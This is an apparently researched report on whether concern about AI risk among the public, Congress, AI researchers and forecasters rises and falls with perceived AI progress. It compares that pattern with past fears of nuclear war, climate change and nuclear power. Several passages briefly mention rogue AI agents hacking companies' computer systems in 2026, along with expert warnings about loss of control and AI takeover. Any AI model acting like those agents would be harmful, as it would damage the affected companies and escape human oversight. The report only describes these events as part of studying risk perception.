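Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is the best evidence that Congress does not lose interest when AI progress seems to slow. They introduced it less than two months after GPT-5's release. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control. A year later, the senators wrote to congressional leaders that rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the threat to computer systems, and asked for a vote on the same bill.

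This suggests that events affect when a proposal gets attention more than whether anyone makes it. A small group of members of Congress has worried about advanced AI since 2023 and has kept writing bills. When something alarming happens, other members and reporters look for a response, and these bills are already written.

Security incidents seem to be the most effective trigger for Congress, because members named them as their reason for acting and acted before the September warnings. AI progress still mattered, since it took a capable model to hack those companies, but members seem to have responded to it most when it did visible harm. Solender points out that Congress passed its last group of large bipartisan laws after the attack on the Capitol and the COVID pandemic. The AI incidents have done far less damage than either, which may be why Congress has responded with letters and bills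 but no law.

Public opinion's influence is harder to assess. Talk of catastrophe in Congress rose and fell at roughly the same times as extinction concern in YouGov's polls, but both could have been responses to the same news. Representative Bill Foster told Politico that AI was often the top issue voters raised with him, but he is a physicist known for an interest in AI, so the voters who talk to him may not be typical.

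Lobbying has a mixed record. The industry failed to get its moratorium in 2025, and by December 2026 OpenAI had not obtained the mandatory national rules it was asking for. Both efforts sought to change the law, while companies that want to prevent new rules only need Congress to do nothing. It is almost impossible to tell whether IBM's lobbying in 2024 stopped a licensing bill, because the bill would probably have failed anyway.

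### Laws followed a different calendar

Enacted laws show hardly any sign of following jumps and lulls in perceived AI progress. Only four of 221 proposed AI bills passed both houses of Congress in 2024. One of the best-known federal AI laws, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, concerns sexual images shared without consent, including AI fakes.

Counts of laws are also unreliable. Stanford HAI counted 27 American AI laws for 2016 to 2024, then 25 for 2016 to 2025, because it had changed its method. Much of the difficulty in counting comes from large bills, since a single defense act can contain dozens of AI provisions.

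Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* avoids this problem by counting the provisions separately. It found 147 that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. About three-quarters came from the defense acts that Congress passes every year regardless of what happens in AI. The act for fiscal year 2023 contained the largest share. Biden signed it on 23 December 2022, less than four weeks after ChatGPT's release, so Congress must have written most of it before the release.

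States have passed many more AI laws than Congress, and their record also fits poorly with the idea that politicians act when AI progress seems to be speeding up. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required safety tests for the most advanced models. In September 2025, during the perceived lull in progress after GPT-5, he signed a milder law that requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. Newsom probably based his decisions more on what the bills contained than on news about AI progress.

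## Did AI researchers and executives become more worried as AI improved?

People who build or study AI see its progress firsthand, so they should depend less than the public on headlines and warnings. In the year after ChatGPT appeared, AI researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner, but their estimates of extinction risk hardly changed. Since then, forecasters have mostly moved their dates later when AI progress seemed to slow down and earlier when it sped up. There is much less evidence about whether their level of worry also changed.

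### Researchers expected AI sooner but did not fear it more

The longest record comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a repeated survey of researchers who have recently published in leading venues. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes a wave that ran from June to August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the next wave, about seven months after GPT-4's release.

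In both waves, researchers asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. They also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and how likely AI was to end in disaster.

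| | Summer 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 |
| Even chance that machines can do every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, median | 5% | 5% |
| The same, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Chance that advanced AI's long-run effect is extremely bad, median | 5% | 5% |
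| The same, mean | 14% | 9% |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Their dates for specific tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks included in both waves of the survey, researchers expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may therefore have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their views of particular skills.

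AI researchers changed their expectations of machine intelligence but stayed about as worried as before. Among the American public, unease rose sharply even though expectations barely changed.

The surveys could have missed a small change in the extinction figures. Only 149 people answered that version of the question in 2022, so the margin of error for the difference between the two means is nearly 4 percentage points. But a separate question, about inability to control AI causing extinction, gave the same result. Its median was 10% in both waves, and its mean went from 20.5% to 19.4%.

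Researchers became less worried on the broader question about extremely bad outcomes. The share who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. They also became slightly less likely to expect extremely good outcomes, so their views moved away from both extremes. More than half of those asked in 2023 thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

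### Why the dates moved and the risk did not

The wording of the questions partly explains this. The question about extremely bad outcomes had respondents assume that human-level AI would exist at some point. Someone who moved their forecast for its arrival from 2060 to 2047 would have no reason to change their answer about bad outcomes, unless they thought that having less time to prepare made AI more dangerous.

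The extinction question had no deadline either. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a version limited to the next 100 years, and the mean answer was 14.4%, compared with 16.2% without the limit. Researchers evidently thought most of the danger would come within a century. Both 2047 and 2060 are within that period, so the shift from 2060 to 2047 would probably not have shown up even in answers to the version with a deadline.

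Experts think faster progress makes AI riskier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts and successful forecasters who regularly answer questions. Panel members estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The figures are the median expert's answers.

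| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These answers show why a large change in expected progress might barely alter an overall estimate of risk. Suppose that progress can only be slow or rapid, and that p is the probability that it is rapid. Then:

risk by 2100 = 2% × (1 − p) + 10% × p = 2% + 8% × p

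Doubling p, the probability of rapid progress, from 20% to 40% would raise the risk by 2100 from 3.6% to 5.2%, and someone who rounds to the nearest 5% might answer 5% both times. If progress is rapid, the risk is about 12 times as high by 2030, compared with five times as high by 2100. A reaction to a jump or lull in progress would therefore be easier to detect with a question about the next few years.

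Even in the panel's slow scenario, AI keeps improving. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post criticizing the panel's wording, argues that the scenario already includes contested advances, such as in household robots. If AI stopped improving, experts might put the risk below 2%.

Another possibility is that many people say 5% when they think something is unlikely but can't rule it out. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that researchers who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Some other medians were just as stable. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher put the chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI at 20%. Answers like these may reflect a general attitude that doesn't change when one impressive model is released.

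It is unclear whether researchers' fears have changed since 2023. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 and promised to publish the results, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still took researchers' predicted dates from the 2023 survey.

### Forecasters changed direction twice in 2025 and 2026

Evidence from the lull after GPT-5 comes mostly from people who publish and revise forecasts. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared forecasts by 14 named forecasters and groups, including FutureSearch itself, and by Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. It used roughly the same milestone for all, the point when AI can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

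Most of these forecasts shifted to earlier dates between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several shifted to later dates, including those of Metaculus and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and only the writer Benjamin Todd's shifted to an earlier one. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast chose an earlier date.

The tracking hypothesis would predict this if it were about expected dates instead of worry. This isn't a clean test, though, because FutureSearch grouped the forecasts into four points in time, which would hide any reaction to the talk of a scaling wall in late 2024. Some forecasts also changed for reasons other than AI news. For example, the forecaster Eli Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, a month before GPT-5, after correcting a forecasting model.

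GPT-5 did affect some forecasts. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. The probability for 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. METR's measurements put GPT-5 on an already steep trend, but the earlier forecast had given real weight to progress much faster than that trend, and a model that only kept up with it was evidence against such fast progress.

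Insiders also seem to have decided that the lull was over before the public had reason to. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (80,000 Hours, 2026), the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed that view two months later. In early April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the forecast dates for an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than do without it. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

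Their reasons, which did not include Mythos, came mainly from measurements. METR's data suggested that the length of the programming tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. They were also impressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and by how quickly programmers had started using the company's coding tool.

If AI had been looking impressive again since about December, YouGov's poll at the start of April came after a lull of perhaps four months and then several months of recovery. The poll would then be weaker evidence that people stay worried during a lull, although few members of the public were reading METR's charts, so they may not have noticed the recovery.

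The largest recent change followed another measurement, METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a company would probably have an AI in 2027 that could replace all its human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only even odds of this before 2029. The August update, which followed most of the summer's hacking incidents, had barely changed the group's dates.

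Their worry also became more urgent. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they thought companies were not on course to make such an AI safe in time. Their worry could become more urgent even if they thought AI was no more dangerous than before, because there is less time to prepare for a danger one year away than for one several years away.

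### A panel that answered the same question twice

These forecasters chose when to publish, and people whose views have changed may be more eager to publish. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids this problem by asking the same people again. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares their answers from summer 2025 with those from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists forecast how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

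| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts and superforecasters raised their estimates more than the public did, as one would expect if they followed progress more closely. But about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. One survey was done before the lull and the other after it, so they can't show whether estimates dipped during it.

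People who expect AI to have a bigger effect don't necessarily expect a worse one. In the later survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. Yet in the survey that followed, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts were more likely than the public to expect an AI disaster that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by 2050 (62% against 35%). Experts can apparently expect such a disaster and still think AI will do more good than harm.

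### What well-known insiders have said

Comparing statements by individuals seems more direct, but it is hard to do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought in early 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. In October 2026, the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that he expected it in two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer".

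The first statement implies 2028 to 2030 and the second implies late 2028 to late 2029, so much of the apparent change is just the passage of time. However, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives a different forecast by Hassabis from that year, 2030 to 2035, and the change would be much larger if measured from that one.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has been more consistent. In 2023 he gave even odds of AGI by 2028. In November 2026, Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reported a provisional estimate that was only somewhat higher, and "minimal AGI" may be an easier milestone. His forecast has changed little through two lulls and several jumps in perceived progress.

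In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton said that he had until recently thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. At a public lecture in November 2026, described in Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*, he said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

At the same event, Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In April 2023, he had put the chance of a takeover at 22%, but not within so short a period. Many people would call 22% a high risk, so he may not think a takeover is more likely now, but he clearly thinks it could come soon.

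Surveys of executives add little, because the best-known one was a single poll. At a Yale summit in June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, 42% of 119 chief executives said that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Most of them ran companies that use AI rather than build it. Without a repeat poll, we can't tell whether their answers reflected a lasting view or a reaction to that month's news.

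### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the estimates of risk would be too high. AI Impacts argues that this bias is small, because the invitation did not mention risk and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Groups that responded less often also differed from other respondents in both directions, with women expecting less extreme outcomes and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates seeing more risk.

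A bias that stayed constant between waves would affect the measured level of concern more than the change in it. The sample did change, since the 2023 wave invited researchers who had published in six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

Question wording is a larger problem. People in the 2023 survey expected machines to be able to do every task in 17 years when they were given a probability and asked for a year, but their answers implied 34 years when they were given a year and asked for a probability. That gap is bigger than the whole shift in forecasts since 2022, although the shift is probably real because the 2022 and 2023 surveys both combined the two formats.

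In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the median respondent gave a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Some of the 2016 respondents also answered again in 2019, and their combined forecast for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076, even though AI had improved in the meantime.

Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. People who think AI is very dangerous may avoid building it, which would make ordinary AI researchers seem less worried than they otherwise would. A reader of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out the opposite problem, that leaders in AI safety are likely to be unusually concerned.

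Executives have the most obvious incentive to say AGI is close, since doing so can attract investors, but their forecasts have held up fairly well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much too little, AI experts somewhat too little, and AI company leaders slightly too much. Todd had also argued for early AGI dates, so this finding supports his own position.

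Researchers' dates for mathematics were too late. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI published its solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years later. As late as 2025, a quarter of the experts on the panel put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at only about 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Researchers who underestimate progress this badly may also be underestimating the risk, but their forecasting errors don't show that they are, because an AI can be more capable than they expected and still be safe.

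## What happened to other public fears when events went quiet?

AI has had only two lulls since ChatGPT, so older fears give a longer record of how people react when alarming news stops. Fears of nuclear war and climate change both faded at times when the danger was just as large or growing. Public attention usually faded first, and the laws and agencies created during the alarm often remained.

### The issue-attention cycle

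The best-known account of this pattern dates from the height of American enthusiasm for protecting the environment. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to a problem follows a cycle of excitement and boredom more than it follows the problem itself. The cycle has five stages:

1. The problem exists, and is often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
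2. A dramatic series of events makes the public suddenly aware of the problem, and confident that someone can solve it soon.
3. People gradually realize that a solution would cost a lot and that many of them benefit from the cause. Drivers, for example, dislike smog but want to keep their cars.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some avoid a frightening subject and others are bored, while a newer issue is usually reaching its own second stage.
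5. The problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals, but more than it did before the public discovered it.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through this cycle if it had three features: it harms a minority much more than it harms most people, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting, or no longer is. AI arguably has the first two. Its present harms fall mainly on a minority, such as people who lose work to it, while far more people use chatbots. But new models and incidents have kept AI exciting for most of the past four years.

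Downs also claimed that institutions created in the second stage almost always survive the loss of public interest. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the government set up in the 1960s to fight poverty. The example turned out to fit his claim poorly. Congress replaced the office a few years after he wrote and abolished its successor in 1981, though some of its programs, such as Head Start preschools, still exist.

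A broader test partly supports the claim. In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) collected 2,071 cases between 1933 and mid-1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or closed an organization. Five policy areas had, on average, 66% more of these changes after their busiest decade than before it. However, the "1930s" in the data covered only about seven years and the "1970s" more than twelve, which makes later activity look greater. Measuring each area's share of all government reorganization avoids this problem, and those results are mixed. Welfare's share rose from 2–3% before its 1960s peak to 5% afterward, but transportation's fell from an average of about 5% before its peak to 4% afterward.

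Peters and Hogwood also compared these peaks with answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. In seven of 12 policy areas, government activity peaked in the same decade as public interest, and in four, including the environment, it peaked in the decade after. A government can therefore still be building agencies after public interest has declined.

Public support can last too. In Britain, alarm about the environment had declined by 1980, but *The Countryside in 1980* (Clifford and Lowe, 1980) found that support for the environmental movement was still strong.

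### Disasters that lead to laws

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what he called potential focusing events, which can start such a cycle. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, describes them as sudden and fairly rare. They do harm or reveal that harm is possible, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time.

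Downs expected interest to fade as the costs of a solution became clear. Birkland's account leaves more room for lasting change, because a government may act before interest fades. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed airport security around the world.

Many disasters don't change policy, though. School shootings get enormous attention but seldom lead to new laws, partly because rival groups put forward many competing explanations. DeLeo and colleagues also cite evidence that governments rarely act because of a single event, and tend to act after they have accumulated experience of a problem.

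According to one study, COVID-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it spread over weeks, affected the whole world and was known to health officials before the public. Congress passed 11 laws in response between March and August 2020. Nearly all dealt with the immediate effects, through measures such as business loans and sick pay, and none reorganized the government to prevent the next pandemic. The study ended during the pandemic, so it may have missed later reforms.

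AI progress resembles the pandemic more than the oil spill, since it is gradual and experts see it first. The release of ChatGPT was sudden and public but did little obvious harm. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 fit Birkland's definition better, because they had identifiable victims and revealed a larger danger, although the companies knew about them before the public did. Congress has not yet passed a law in response, but the Oil Pollution Act also took almost 17 months after the spill.

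### Nuclear war faded from view twice

Americans stopped talking about nuclear war in the mid-1960s while the superpowers kept building weapons. In *From Activism to Apathy*, Boyer (1984) reported that 64% of Americans in 1959 named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16%, and the issue soon disappeared from the list of urgent problems.

Boyer dates the change to September 1963, when the Senate approved a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. Magazines then published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

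The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty removed much of the visible evidence of nuclear danger. In the 1950s, radioactive rain had fallen on Chicago and radioactive strontium had turned up in milk. Underground tests helped the United States and the Soviet Union develop new weapons without frightening parents. The work on OpenAI's o3 model was similarly out of sight while people were talking about AI scaling hitting a wall.

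The drop from 64% to 16% means that fewer people named nuclear war to pollsters, but fear itself may have fallen much less. By 1965 the Vietnam War and civil rights were competing answers to the same question. When a power failure blacked out the Northeast that November, many people assumed that a nuclear war had begun, so they can't have forgotten the danger.

Fear of nuclear war returned in the early 1980s as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. In 1982, huge crowds marched in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and voters in eight of nine states approved ballot measures supporting one. At the end of 1983, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993), 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. By 1989, the share had fallen to 29%.

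In between, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles, but they still had more than 50,000 nuclear warheads. People weren't necessarily complacent, because the Cold War was ending, which probably made war less likely however many warheads there were. So the 1980s show that fear can fall while most of the weapons remain, but they don't show that it falls when the danger is unchanged.

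Vivid warnings seem to have had less effect than events. In late 1983, scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter", and much of the country watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. In a master's thesis on nuclear anxiety in those years, Powell found that the public did not see nuclear war as more imminent afterward. This may be because people were already about as frightened as they could be.

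People can also believe in a danger without worrying about it much. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) compared the public to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying. She understood the diagnosis but rarely worried, because she thought nothing she did would change the odds. In the 1990s, Pew Research Center's *Public Apathetic about Nuclear Terrorism* reported that 72% of Americans saw a chance that terrorists would attack a US city with a weapon of mass destruction, but only 13% worried about it a great deal and 59% were not worried.

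Not every measure of nuclear fear fell after the Cold War. *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment* (Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke, 1994) surveyed 1,301 members of the public, and a majority thought that nuclear war had become more likely. This is hard to reconcile with the 29% figure from 1989 unless people had become more afraid again or were thinking of smaller wars between other countries.

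Public interest in the nuclear threat stayed low, even though FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) described the threat as growing and looked for ways to make the public care about it. Even official interest lapsed for decades. According to Mian (2026), the United Nations is now preparing its first study of nuclear war since the 1980s.

Worry about AI could last longer than worry about nuclear weapons because people use AI themselves, which makes it harder to forget, but it could also fade more easily because many of them like it. A more important difference is that nuclear fear faded after governments had signed treaties, whereas the lulls in AI came from disappointing products and reports of slower progress. Americans in 1963 had been told that someone was dealing with the problem. It is impossible to tell how much of their relief came from the treaty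 and how much from the quiet that followed.

### Climate concern fell while the planet warmed

Climate change is a better test of whether concern can fall without a treaty or a real improvement, because there was neither. Gallup asks Americans each March how much they worry about global warming. The share who worried a great deal or a fair amount fell from 66% in 2008 to 51% in 2011, although 2010 tied for the hottest year on record at the time. It was still only 55% in 2015, then rose to 64% in 2016 and 66% in 2017.

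Researchers disagree about the cause of the fall. In *Declining public concern about climate change*, Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal (2012) blamed the recession. They argued that politics, media coverage and short-term weather could not explain why opinion changed so suddenly, and pointed out that concern had dropped in Europe too. People who fear for their jobs may worry less about a distant problem, or may not want to believe in a problem that is expensive to solve.

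Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and J. Craig Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly index of concern. They found that the economy and elite cues, such as the positions politicians took in Congress, had the largest effects. Media coverage also had an effect, but it largely reflected the economy and elite cues. Extreme weather had no detectable effect on national opinion, and new scientific information had very little effect.

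Both studies compare national trends, and the recession arrived at about the same time as a Democratic president, a fight in Congress over a climate bill and a scandal about climate scientists' leaked emails. Following individuals helps to separate the effects of these events. *Public opinion on climate change* (Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz, 2017) used interviews with the same Americans before and after the worst of the recession. It found little sign that people hit harder by the recession were more likely to change their minds, and some evidence that political cues mattered.

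The timing of the recovery in concern also suggests that the recession was not the whole explanation. By March 2015, unemployment was nearly back to its early 2008 level, but concern had regained only four of the 15 points it had lost. The largest rise came over the following year, which included the Paris climate agreement and the start of a presidential campaign.

Concern about global warming recovered unevenly. In 2017, 66% of Democrats worried about it a great deal, compared with 18% of Republicans. Party identity seems to make concern last longer in one party, whose politicians keep repeating the warning, but limit its spread beyond that party. Liberals and conservatives have also grown further apart in their fear of AI, but the gap is much smaller.

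Climate change is also the closest case to AI in that both dangers grow gradually and are hard for most people to judge for themselves, which leaves room for elites to influence opinion. But climate change brings few sudden surprises, and weather disasters happen in every decade. A new AI model can do something no machine has done before, so sudden advances in AI may affect opinion more than heat waves do.

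### Nuclear power after the accidents

Support for nuclear power recovered much more slowly after accidents. In polls by CBS News and *The New York Times*, 69% of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants in 1977. In April 1979, days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, 46% did. The share fell to 34% in 1986, after the far worse accident at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. Some of the first drop may have come before Three Mile Island, since the two polls were almost two years apart.

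Approval had recovered to 57% by 2008, after 22 years without a comparable accident. It then dropped to 43% in March 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Each accident seems to have lowered approval for years, but a long enough quiet period reversed most of the drop.

Within nine months of the first accident, at Three Mile Island, American power companies also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and it still does so. They then ordered no new reactors for three decades, but this is weaker evidence of the power of public fear, because high costs had already ended most orders before the accident.

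No known AI incident has killed people on the scale of Chernobyl. The major events in AI have mostly been achievements, which can impress people as much as they frighten them. If the nuclear case is a guide, worry caused by an accident should last longer than worry caused by an impressive model. People who dislike nuclear power can also oppose it without giving up much, since electricity from other sources works just as well, but many people would have to give up a tool they use every week to avoid AI.

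### Three decades of AI in *The New York Times*

AI went through a much longer lull than either of the recent ones. Around 1987, after several years of high expectations, companies and governments lost patience with AI and cut their spending, beginning what researchers call an AI winter. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examines *The New York Times*' coverage of the field from January 1986 to mid-2016, which includes both the winter and the revival.

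Fast and Horvitz started with more than three million articles and pulled out every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", over 8,000 in all. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph on five-point scales for relevance to AI and for optimism or pessimism, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. Fast and Horvitz dropped paragraphs with an average relevance of 3 or less and grouped the rest by article. They then divided the number of AI articles each year by the total number of articles the newspaper published that year.

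AI's share of coverage fell after the AI winter began, reached its lowest point about eight years later, in 1995, and began to rise sharply in late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. So when AI progress disappointed people, the newspaper seems to have printed fewer articles of both kinds, rather than replacing fearful articles with reassuring ones.

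One fear, that AI was not making enough progress, did grow during the slow years and peaked in 1988. It later became less common, and many of the recent articles that mention it refer to the earlier disappointment.

Fear of losing control of AI grew instead. By the 2010s, the share of AI articles that mentioned it was more than three times as high as in the 1980s. AI articles had also become more common, so the share of all the newspaper's articles that mentioned this fear must have grown even more. Fear that AI would take jobs also rose sharply, as did hope that it would improve healthcare.

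These trends are based on small numbers. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in 30 years, fewer than eight a year on average. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear if at least one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses, it caught every real example that any worker had found, but about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected were false positives. Requiring two votes would have removed the false positives but missed 41% of the real examples.

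The cause of the 2009 revival in interest is also unclear. It followed both renewed work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and a front-page story about a meeting where scientists had discussed AI's long-term risks. To check that the trend wasn't limited to one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program to find the same fear in Reddit posts, and it became more common there too between 2010 and 2015.

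Hardly anyone polled Americans about AI in the 1990s, so there is no way to tell whether public worry followed the coverage. The AI winter is also an imperfect comparison for a lull today, because in 1987 most people had never knowingly used AI, few feared it, and there was no large movement concerned about its risks.

### Why some fears lasted longer

Repeated events best explain how long a fear stays prominent. Nuclear power had three famous accidents in 32 years, and approval fell after each. Fear of nuclear war returned when relations with the Soviet Union got worse. Fear caused by a single shock usually faded, but it sometimes took longer than the few months that the first AI lull lasted.

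Organized groups did less to keep public fears alive than one might expect. Some of the groups that opposed nuclear testing fell apart within a year of the test ban treaty, so they seem to have depended on public fear as much as they sustained it. Environmental groups did better, perhaps partly because the environmental laws of the 1970s gave them permanent work suing companies and agencies that broke the rules. Most AI safety groups have nothing similar in federal law, but many have wealthy donors who can keep them going when the public loses interest.

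Laws and treaties can preserve the effects of public concern, but they can also make the concern fade. The test ban protected people from fallout and also persuaded many that the wider problem was being solved. The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies could reassure people in the same way. But a treaty or law still restricts governments and companies after the public stops thinking about it, while a voluntary promise may not.

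Support for restrictions can grow during a calm period. Boyer notes that opposition to nuclear testing grew when tension with the Soviet Union eased and weakened when tension rose. By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to tests. People may be more willing to accept limits on a dangerous technology when they are less afraid of a rival who has it. Rivalry with China could therefore affect support for AI regulation as much as the pace of progress does.

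Opinions of AI may also depend less on what people expect it to achieve than these comparisons assume. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany to judge 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years. How good or bad people considered each one depended on its risks and, even more, its benefits, but wasn't significantly related to how likely they thought it was. The study compared topics at a single point in time, so it doesn't show how opinions change. But if changes in opinion follow the same pattern, people who decide that a frightening use of AI is further off may not dislike it any less.

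AI has frightened many people, but it has never been a leading public issue the way nuclear war was in 1959. By this measure, public concern about AI has not yet reached the peak after which Downs expected interest to decline.

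## What would an apparent stall in AI do to concern?

Suppose AI appears to stop improving for two years or more, while people keep using existing systems. Nothing in late 2026 suggests that such a stall is close. Polls since 2023 suggest that if one came, fear of extinction would fall more than general unease, and people's reasons for disliking AI might change more than how much they dislike it.

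### Three kinds of stall

In a real stall, the best AI systems would stop getting better. Measurements such as METR's would level off, and researchers would notice before the public did. The existing systems would remain. The American Prospect (2025) argued a month after GPT-5's release that language models are a useful technology that will stay in some form. A stall that began now would leave much stronger models in use than were available then, including some that can break into companies' computers. The danger from superintelligence would recede, but the danger from existing AI might grow as more people learned to misuse it.

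In a purely perceived stall, AI keeps improving but most people think it has stopped, as happened when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argued about a week later that GPT-5 was a refinement of earlier models, and that OpenAI had misled people by giving it a name they associated with a big leap. OpenAI might have avoided the bad headlines if it had called o3 "GPT-5" instead. Companies could also cause such a stall by keeping their best models to themselves, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos.

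In a financial crash, investors decide that AI companies are worth much less, whatever the technology can do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, told Fortune (2025) that the AI boom reminded him of Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character who runs off a cliff and hangs in midair before he falls. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?*, the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund also warned of an AI bubble that autumn. A crash could cause a real stall, because companies need investors' money to train new models. It would also make the polls harder to interpret, since people have other things to worry about in a recession.

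### A worked projection

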